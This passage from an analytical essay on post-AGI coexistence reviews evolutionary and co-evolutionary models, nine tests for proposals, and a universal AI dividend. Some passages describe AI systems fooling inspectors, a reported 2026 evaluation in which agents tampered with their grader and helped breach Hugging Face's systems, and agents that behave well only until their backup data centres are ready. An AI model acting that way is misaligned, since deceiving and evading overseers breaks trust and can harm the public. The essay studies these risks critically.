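*H* / (*G* + *H*),

where *G* is the good a helpful copy does and *H* the harm that any other copy does. If a helpful copy does nine times as much good as another does harm, humans need a share of 0.10, and the limits tighten.

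| | For any helping at all | For a share above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of human repairs, with no self-repair | Above 0.855 | Above 0.915 |
| Self-repair relative to human repair, with perfect accuracy | Below 0.20 | Below 0.10 |

An accuracy of 0.95 and self-repair of 0.05 are each good enough alone, but together they give a share of 0.091. People would then slowly die out, even with about one AI copy in eleven still helping them. A ratio of nine to one is also generous. If good and harm were equal, humans would need a share of 0.50, which repairs could never sustain with these values of *p* and *c*.

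Repairs are a weak incentive because failures are rare. People could also reward helpful copies in normal cycles, with money, data or hardware. If the reward is a fraction *B* of a copy's normal income, selection favours helping all the time once

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*.

With an accuracy of 0.95 and *c* = 0.10, a reward of about 11% would be enough. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, since customers already pay more for products that serve them well. But people can offer such a reward only if they have money or something else that AI systems want, so it does little for people who have already lost their incomes.

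### Three ways the balance can fail

A lineage could also protect itself against failures by spending its income on backup data centres. With perfect accuracy and *c* = 0.10, spending 1% of its income on helping humans gets 10% of its copies restored after a failure. If spending 1% on backups would restore more than that, selection favours backups. Lo and Zhao find that helping then drops straight to zero, so a government watching for a gradual decline would get no warning.

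Helping can also disappear because AI becomes too common. If people's repair capacity is fixed, more copies have to share it. Suppose self-repair is only 2% of human repair, which gives a helpful share of about 0.18. If the AI population grows tenfold, each copy can expect a tenth as much human repair. Self-repair is then 20% of human repair, and helping almost disappears, even though nobody has invented anything or become less careful. If AI can keep growing without human help, the loss eventually becomes permanent. Otherwise, its population can't grow without limit, and helping may or may not return. The effect also depends on the kind of repair, because a technician can visit only one data centre at a time, but a software patch works for every copy.

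The last failure is that people may not make the effort to find out which systems were helpful, since the benefits of helpful AI may go to everybody. If careful people never make mistakes and everyone else restores systems at random, then by Lo and Zhao's formula more than 71% of people would have to be careful before selection favoured any helping. If the careless share fully in the benefits, they do slightly better than the careful and gradually replace them. Carefulness can spread if the careful keep enough of the benefits for themselves, but only once enough people already practise it.

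Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as inherited. This part of their model is hard to take literally, because people can change their habits quickly and can pay inspectors out of taxes. But the same problem could spread much faster among companies. A hospital that checks how its suppliers' agents treat the public has higher costs than one that buys from the cheapest supplier. That is a good reason to make the checking a public job.

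### A race that depends on breakdowns

The number of people also matters, because more people can do more repairs. That makes helping them more worthwhile for AI, which in turn lets the human population grow. If the population shrinks instead, people can do fewer repairs and AI has less reason to help them, so the population can shrink further.

Lo and Zhao simulated this for AI that can partly repair itself, with *p* = 0.10, *c* = 0.20, an accuracy of 0.98 and a required share of 0.32, which differ from the values above. At the start, there are too few people to make the AI helpful enough, but also too little AI to do them much harm. The outcome depends on whether helping passes 0.32 before AI becomes common enough to make the human population decline.

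Humans won this race within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. All the runs began in the same state and differed only in when the failures happened. In one run that went well, AI suffered five failures during the first human generation, which gave people time to grow in number. In a run that went badly, AI suffered only one failure during that generation.

Lo and Zhao chose the values behind the 52% to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast. But it is worrying that the same society, with the same laws and technology, could reach either outcome depending on how often its machines broke down in the first few decades.

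In this model, AI that can't repair itself could not drive people to extinction. As people became scarce, AI failures would go unrepaired, the AI population would collapse, and the human population would then recover. Foxes and rabbits can go through similar cycles. Dependence can thus protect human survival even when AI isn't helpful enough to let people thrive, though it would not spare people born during a decline from hardship.

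### Why control may not leave lasting alignment

People still decide which AI systems to run and copy, and before they lose that power they could use it to select for helpful ones. Lo and Zhao see two problems with this approach.

Penalties can select for systems that only pretend to be helpful. Suppose inspectors misjudge one system in ten, and people make fewer copies of any system judged unhelpful. If the penalty is too small, systems still do best by ignoring people. If it is very large, occasional mistakes badly hurt even honest systems, and a system that puts its effort into fooling the inspectors may do better. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a 30% cut in copying favours real helpfulness, while a 90% cut favours pretence. More accurate inspection widens the range of penalties that work, so improving it may be more effective than punishing more harshly.

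There is some evidence that AI systems put effort into fooling inspectors. Lo and Zhao cite an OpenAI evaluation from 2026 in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The other problem is that control changes which lineages are common, but not which ones would grow fastest without it. If control ends and people stop rewarding helpful systems, less helpful ones spread until they dominate.

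Helping could take a long time to decline after control ends. In three sets of simulations with 50 AI cycles per human generation, helping averaged at least 0.87 during the first human generation without control, but later fell towards levels between 0.20 and 0.48. The typical time to get close to those levels ranged from 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. A government that lifted its controls could therefore cite decades of good behaviour by AI systems as proof that it was right, even if its decision would eventually be fatal.

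People may also lose control without deciding to give it up. Staying able to manage without AI takes substantial resources and helps only when AI fails. In another model, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours independence in a fraction of cases equal to the chance of a failure in each human generation divided by the penalty for staying independent. If the penalty is 30% and the chance of a failure is 10%, that fraction is a third. If failures become ten times rarer, it falls to about 3%. The tax office's yearly drill would face the same pressure, because each year without a breakdown would make the week it takes seem less worthwhile.

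### Equations for mutual benefit

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic about stability. He compares humans and AI to species that benefit each other, such as flowers and bees, and wants governance to keep the exchange fair. His equations track the physical security, trust and social legitimacy of every person and AI agent, along with how freely each AI can develop. He combines them into one score for society,

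*J* = α*S* + β*U* + γ*R* + δ*D* − λ*C*,

where *S* is safety, *U* mutual usefulness, *R* the ability to reverse mistakes, *D* AI's freedom to develop and *C* conflict. The Greek letters are weights.

He then assumes that society always moves in whichever direction raises *J* fastest, so the score never falls. But this assumes away the hardest part of the problem. For the fishing boats on the lake, it would mean that every captain catches only as much as is best for the lake as a whole. No inspector would be needed, because no captain would have interests of his own. Lo and Zhao, by contrast, ask whether a lineage gains anything by helping people, and often find that it doesn't.

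Chakraborty also proves that society returns to a single balance from any starting point, as long as a certain condition holds. A version with one variable shows what the condition means. Let *x* be people's physical security, changing at the rate

*b* − *a* × *x* − *v* × *x*³.

Here *b* is outside support, *a* is the strength of restraint minus the strength of mutual reinforcement, and *v* stops runaway growth. If *a* is positive, restraint is stronger and *x* always settles at the same value. If *a* is negative, *x* can have two resting points, one good and one bad, and where it settles depends on its history. In the full model, *a* becomes a large table of numbers, and restraint has to be stronger than reinforcement in every direction. The model defines governance as adding to restraint, so the finding that governance makes coexistence more stable follows from that definition.

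A stable balance may still be bad for people. If *v* is small, *x* settles near *b*/*a*, so adding enough restraint to make *a* ten times as large guarantees the balance more firmly but leaves people with about a tenth of the security.

Chakraborty's simulations are more informative than his proofs because they allow for bad outcomes. They use a simpler system with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points on a grid, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a stagnant state in which neither side gained much. If the condition for a single balance had held, every starting point would have led to the same outcome. The outcome depended mostly on how advanced AI was at the start. Well-governed coexistence scored 0.99, compared with 0.32 for no governance and 0.35 for too much.

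Chakraborty's 52.5% is close to Lo and Zhao's 52% only by coincidence. His simulations have no randomness, and the figure depends on which starting points the grid includes. He describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency rather than measurements of real societies. They don't show that anyone would want to provide the governance that coexistence needs.

### How much weight the Lo and Zhao model can bear

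Lo and Zhao assume that any AI copy that isn't spending its income on people harms them, rather than deriving the harm from an account of prices, jobs or land. But a copy can earn that income by helping people. If it translates contracts for human customers and uses the money to make more copies, its customers are better off, yet it counts as harmful in the model. The assumption seems too pessimistic for an economy in which AI sells mostly to people. It fits better once AI agents trade mainly with one another and compete with people for land and electricity.

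The numbers also depend on the length of a cycle. Suppose the earlier example used six-month cycles and companies instead retrained their systems once a year. If failures arrived at the same rate and helping still cost a tenth of each cycle's income, *p* would be about 0.04 and the favoured share would double to 0.40. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this dependence in a footnote. Because of it, neither 0.20 nor 0.855 should be read as a policy target.

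The main model is also too hopeful in assuming that copies in the same lineage act independently, so that a fifth of them can help while the rest don't. Copies that share weights might all behave alike. Lo and Zhao show that selection would then favour either always helping or never helping. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and perfect accuracy, self-repair worth 0.6% of human repair would be enough to make never helping the better strategy.

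Since nobody can measure most of these quantities, Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they thought reasonable. Without rewards or self-repair, only 2.4% produced enough help for humans to survive. Making any one of four conditions more favourable raised that share to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and improving all four raised it to 99.7%. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal income, with nothing else changed, raised it to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't probabilities, but they suggest that no single improvement is likely to be enough, and that rewarding helpful systems in good times may do more than repairing them in bad ones.

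Finally, the lineages in the model spread or die out without foreseeing the next failure. Capable agents could anticipate it, which might help or hurt people. An agent that expects to need human repairs could decide to be helpful long before selection would have made it so. It could also start building backup data centres early, and behave well only until they were finished.

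## What a convincing solution would have to show

Almost any arrangement could look successful for a few years if an AI agent behaves well only until its backup data centres are ready. So people need to decide in advance what evidence they would require before relying on an arrangement.

After the July 2025 workshop where Carlsmith and Ngo spoke, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that no one had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory" in which human interests are respected after AGI. He thought the best plan available was roughly to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He also wished the organisers had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly to show outsiders how undeveloped the subject is.

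The organisers have sounded slightly more hopeful since then, though mostly about the research. After the second workshop, in December 2025, one wrote that nobody had good answers yet but people were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a talk by Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future" for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026. None of the organisers seems to have withdrawn Duvenaud's verdict.

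The most detailed trajectory to appear since is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which describes step by step how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, AI companies publish their research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and each country can destroy the other's computing power if their deal collapses. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and by the middle of that decade only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". The plan is precise, but Duvenaud also asked for plausibility, which is harder to judge.

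### Two conditions and a list of questions

Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. In the second, they need a lasting arrangement in which humans keep effective control over the future even though AI is more capable and competitive than they are in essentially every field, by a growing margin. Human control and AI superiority are each easy to imagine alone, but a convincing solution has to explain why humans would stay in charge when AI can outcompete them.

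Mowshowitz also considers planning for a good future that humans don't control. He thinks this is possible but very hard, especially if people lose control by accident. His second condition is stricter than requiring that humans flourish, because someone who was happy but dependent on a caring AI would not meet it.

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has broken the problem into research projects. They include the following questions:

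- What would a coherent, feasible and good future look like, and what would the world have to look like in three years to be on course for it? Douglas expects that the better a future is, the less feasible it will be.
- Why are property rights, currencies and legal rights as stable as they are, and when have they broken down?
- How did power move in past upheavals, such as Japan's Meiji Restoration and the East India Company's rule in India?
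- Which signs would show that people are losing influence, and how could governments act on those signs without making them unreliable?
- Which ideas spread among groups of AI agents, and can such groups escape from a bad arrangement that is stable?
- What would a "friendly Leviathan" be like, meaning a collective power that is neither too strong nor absent?

He also warns that competition is not the whole problem. Some technologies, such as certain drugs, make people destroy themselves even when nobody gains a competitive advantage. A world government that ended all harmful competition could still leave that danger in place.

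### Nine tests

These questions, together with the weak points in the arguments for coexistence, suggest nine tests for any proposal.

1. It names the role that humans would hold. Otherwise its supporters can answer a doubt about wages by pointing to property, and a doubt about property by pointing to votes, without showing that people could keep either.
2. The role doesn't rest on a usefulness that will fade. A job that only humans can do protects them until a machine learns it.
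3. No powerful party gains by breaking the arrangement. Goodwill can disappear with a new president or a new model, so a promise is safer if keeping it pays.
4. It survives new entrants, shocks and successor systems. An agreement among the five leading AI companies doesn't bind a sixth. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about customs that discourage people from giving AI too much autonomy, since such customs restrain only humans.
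5. It gives people enough to flourish as well as survive. *Human empowerment in an AI society* argues that central institutions should ideally put a floor under how bad life can get without putting a ceiling on how good it can be. A zoo provides the floor, but it also imposes a ceiling.
6. Someone has both the motive and the means to enforce it. People without power have a strong motive to defend their protections, but the means may belong to agents that don't care.
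7. A path leads there from today. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* surveys hopeful proposals and finds that most describe a destination but skip the dangerous period before it, when there could be a "last scramble" for power.
8. People can see it failing and reverse the failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Mowshowitz uses the poker term "drawing dead" for a player who is still in the game but can no longer win. The warning has to come before that point, whereas *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* predicts that people will notice only afterwards.
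9. Its safeguards don't become a tyranny. Carlsmith raised this danger for limits on competition, and Douglas guesses that putting all advanced AI in one national laboratory would reduce racing but make a coup more likely.

Lo and Zhao's model distinguishes three conditions: that helpful AI emerges, that it persists, and that it helps people enough. People who argue for coexistence often show that one of these holds and assume the other two, which may be harder to establish. A proposal that meets only some of the conditions may still be worth adopting, but people would need to know that the resulting arrangement might last only a few decades.

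### A universal share in AI capital

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). Suppose a more ambitious fund owns 20% of every large AI company, pays everyone in the world an equal dividend and doesn't let anyone sell their share.

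The proposal meets two requirements most clearly. It gives people a clear role as owners, whose dividends would also make them buyers. It also doesn't depend on human usefulness, which will fade, because people would get the money whether or not anybody needed their work.

It does less well on whether powerful parties would gain by breaking it. If the other shareholders managed to cancel the public's 20%, everything they owned would be worth a quarter more. In general, their holdings would grow by

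*s* / (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the public's share. With a public share of 10% they would gain 11%, and with a share of 50% their wealth would double. So a more generous fund is also a more tempting target. A fund with more than half of the votes could block such a plan at a shareholders' meeting, but then its managers would control the industry and would need watching themselves.

New companies are a bigger problem. If companies founded after the fund received its 20% stake make up 90% of the industry's value ten years later, the fund owns only 2% of the industry. A law could require every new company to give the fund 20% of its shares once it reached a certain size. But companies could split up to stay below that size, or move to a country without such a law. Mowshowitz expects some AI agents to use humans as fronts, which would make it hard to tell who owns what.

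Whether the dividend would be enough depends on growth and on how much profit companies pay out. If world output rose tenfold to $1,200 trillion, and AI companies earned 30% of that as profit and paid it all out, each person would receive about $8,700 a year. At today's output, the same fractions would give $870. But fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits. If AI companies reinvested 90%, the dividend would be $870 even after tenfold growth, and people couldn't sell their shares to make up the difference. No dividend would provide the status or purpose that some people get from work.

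There is a path from today to a public dividend, at least within one country. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. A global dividend is much harder to reach. According to a comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, *AI 2040* gives people outside the United States a smaller dividend only because its authors thought this more plausible.

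Alaska also shows how hard enforcement can be. In 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend. Residents noticed immediately, but the state's highest court ruled that the governor had the power to do it, because the legislature had to approve the money each year. The next governor won election promising to restore the full dividend, yet most payments since have been smaller than the old formula would have given. These voters had jobs, free elections and independent courts. People who depended entirely on a dividend would have more reason to defend it but probably less power to do so.

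The last danger is that a government could use the fund to oppress people. If it controlled everybody's income and a fifth of the votes in every AI company, it could suspend payments to people who joined a protest. Individual accounts that only a court could freeze would reduce this risk. The proposal is stronger on where people's income would come from than on who would make sure they kept getting it.

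### How the positions compare

The tables below compare the main positions using the same tests. The marks are judgements, and supporters of each position would dispute some of them. The first table covers what humans would have and whether it would last.

| Position | Names a role | Needs no fading usefulness | No powerful party gains by breaking it | Survives newcomers, shocks and successors | Enough to flourish |
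|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law shared with AI agents | Yes: owner | Yes: property needs no job | Partly: agents could exclude humans | Partly: the human share may shrink | Partly: income, little influence |
| AI rights and trade | Yes: trading partner | No: people need something to sell | Partly: while war is costly | No: stronger agents lose less by fighting | Partly: depends on the terms |
| Competition among many AIs | No: no set role | Partly: kindness might outlast need | Partly: alliances restrain bullies | Partly: variety survives, people may not | Unclear: depends on AI values |
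| Universal share in AI capital | Yes: owner | Yes: dividends need no job | Partly: if courts stay strong | Partly: if newcomers must join | Partly: income, not purpose |
| Decisions reserved for humans | Yes: ruler | Partly: refusal stays valuable, skill may not | No: faster rivals gain | No: pressure to delegate grows | Partly: influence, no income |
| Limits on AI and competition | Partly: buys time for several roles | Partly: people stay useful longer | No: a secret cheat could win everything | Partly: better training methods weaken caps | Unclear: depends on how people use the time |
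| Caring AI guardians | Yes: protected dependant | Yes: care asks for no return | Partly: less caring rivals may gain | Partly: every successor must care | Partly: comfort, little say |
| Merger with AI | Yes: part of a merged system | No: the human part must earn its cost | Partly: if AI can't leave | No: a cheaper part could replace people | Unclear: the whole may thrive without them |
| Selection for helpful AI | Yes: customer and repairer | No: AI may repair itself | Partly: if people reward accurately | No: backups can end helping | Unclear: the model covers survival |

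The second table covers how people would reach the arrangement, defend it and correct it.

| Position | Has an enforcer | Has a path from today | Failure is visible and reversible | Avoids tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law shared with AI agents | Partly: agents protect their own claims | Yes: property law exists | Partly: theft shows, slow dilution may not | Yes: needs no central ruler |
| AI rights and trade | Partly: courts, while they can restrain AI | Partly: some states are banning AI rights | No: rights are hard to take back | Yes: power stays divided |
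| Competition among many AIs | Partly: alliances of agents | Partly: needs many aligned systems | No: nobody can order a correction | Partly: agents could merge |
| Universal share in AI capital | Partly: voters may lack the means | Yes: national funds exist | Partly: cuts show, lost control may not | Partly: fund managers gain power |
| Decisions reserved for humans | Partly: courts, if officials can refuse | Yes: European law has examples | Partly: drills can reveal lost skills | Yes: many officials share power |
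| Limits on AI and competition | Partly: inspectors, while chips are scarce | Partly: rival states must agree | Partly: secret projects are hard to find | No: surveillance could keep growing |
| Caring AI guardians | Partly: other guardians | No: nobody can reliably build the care | No: contented people may not notice | Partly: needs a right to switch |
| Merger with AI | Partly: a state could require pairing | No: families don't inherit AI | No: the parts lose their independence | No: whoever controls inheritance gains power |
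| Selection for helpful AI | Partly: public inspectors | Partly: customers already reward usefulness | No: decline may take centuries to show | Yes: many customers can do the selecting |

Giving way to AI is missing because it avoids most of these problems by giving up what the tests protect.

No position clearly provides an enforcer, which seems to be the most serious gap. A trusted enforcer would also make theft less profitable, bring newcomers under the rules and correct failures. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds the same gap in liberal proposals that let everyone leave a community they dislike. These proposals need an authority to make communities let people go, and nobody can leave that authority.

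Supporters of guardianship may reply that a benevolent superintelligence would be the enforcer. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would prefer to let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people have determined that it is fully aligned. If people could determine that, his preference would be reasonable, since a human veto might only make things worse. But Teslo doubts that anyone could, and also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world or how most of humanity would have consented to it.

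Combining positions might fill some of the gaps. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* treats its visions as ingredients, and *AI 2040* combines several. As Buteau describes it in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments limit new computing power and robots, auction permits for them, and spend the proceeds on a dividend. The dividend therefore depends on the limit, because companies won't bid much for permits once they stop being scarce. The human role may not last either. One of the scenario's authors wrote in a comment on *AI 2040* that by the epilogue people should in practice mostly be handing decisions to AI.

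Other combinations can fail because one part weakens another. For example, giving AI agents property rights could shrink the public fund's share of wealth. A combined plan therefore has to pass the tests as a whole.

### What could count as evidence

A formal model can show which assumptions an argument needs. Douglas complains that many existing models assume that property rights will hold. A better model would let AI agents decide every year whether to honour human claims, and would show when they stop. Economists could use it to see which quantities they had to measure, though it wouldn't predict how real agents will choose.

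Detailed scenarios can also expose bad plans. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that other proposals for managing advanced AI are too abstract for readers to find their contradictions. *AI 2040* supports his point, since its detail made it easier to criticise. One reader objected that the scenario needs political leaders, by 2028, to think about AI much as safety researchers do, and asked why the government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies. However, a scenario with no contradictions may still be very unlikely.

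Long-running simulations could go further, because researchers can now run experiments with hundreds of interacting agents. A useful one might give a few hundred people real money and property in an online economy and let AI agents trade, lobby and start companies there for a year. The agents could also stop paying people what they owed them. The researchers would add a stronger model every month and run several copies of the economy under each set of laws. If people lost everything in every copy under one set of laws, that would be strong evidence against those laws. Success would be weaker evidence, because the agents might behave better if they realised it was an experiment.

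Trials in real institutions avoid some of this doubt, but they take a long time. An arrangement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years and only a 13% chance of lasting a century, so a thirty-year success would be weak evidence that it was stable. To be fairly confident that the yearly risk was below 1%, researchers would need about 300 trial-years without a collapse, such as thirty towns for ten years each. Even then, the result would hold only if the towns didn't all share the same weakness and later AI was no more capable than the AI in the trial. Researchers would learn more by deliberately bringing in stronger agents and rewarding them for finding a legal way around the rules.

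Governments also need indicators they can track outside of trials. These might include how much new AI wealth reaches ordinary owners, how often officials overrule AI, and whether they can still work without it, which Moon and Boudreaux want institutions to check. Douglas recommends using varied indicators and allowing for important things that are hard to measure. He points out that governments may have their own reasons to reduce human influence, so it would be safer for someone else to collect the figures.

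An indicator helps only if a bad reading leads to action. A legislature could pass a rule now that would make the government stop issuing permits for new data centres if pension funds, public funds and small shareholders received less than half of the new wealth from AI for two years running. Companies would look for ways round such a rule, and Douglas expects red tape against gradual disempowerment to fail in the long term. But he calls it "pretty crucial in the short term", while people are still working out what could replace it.
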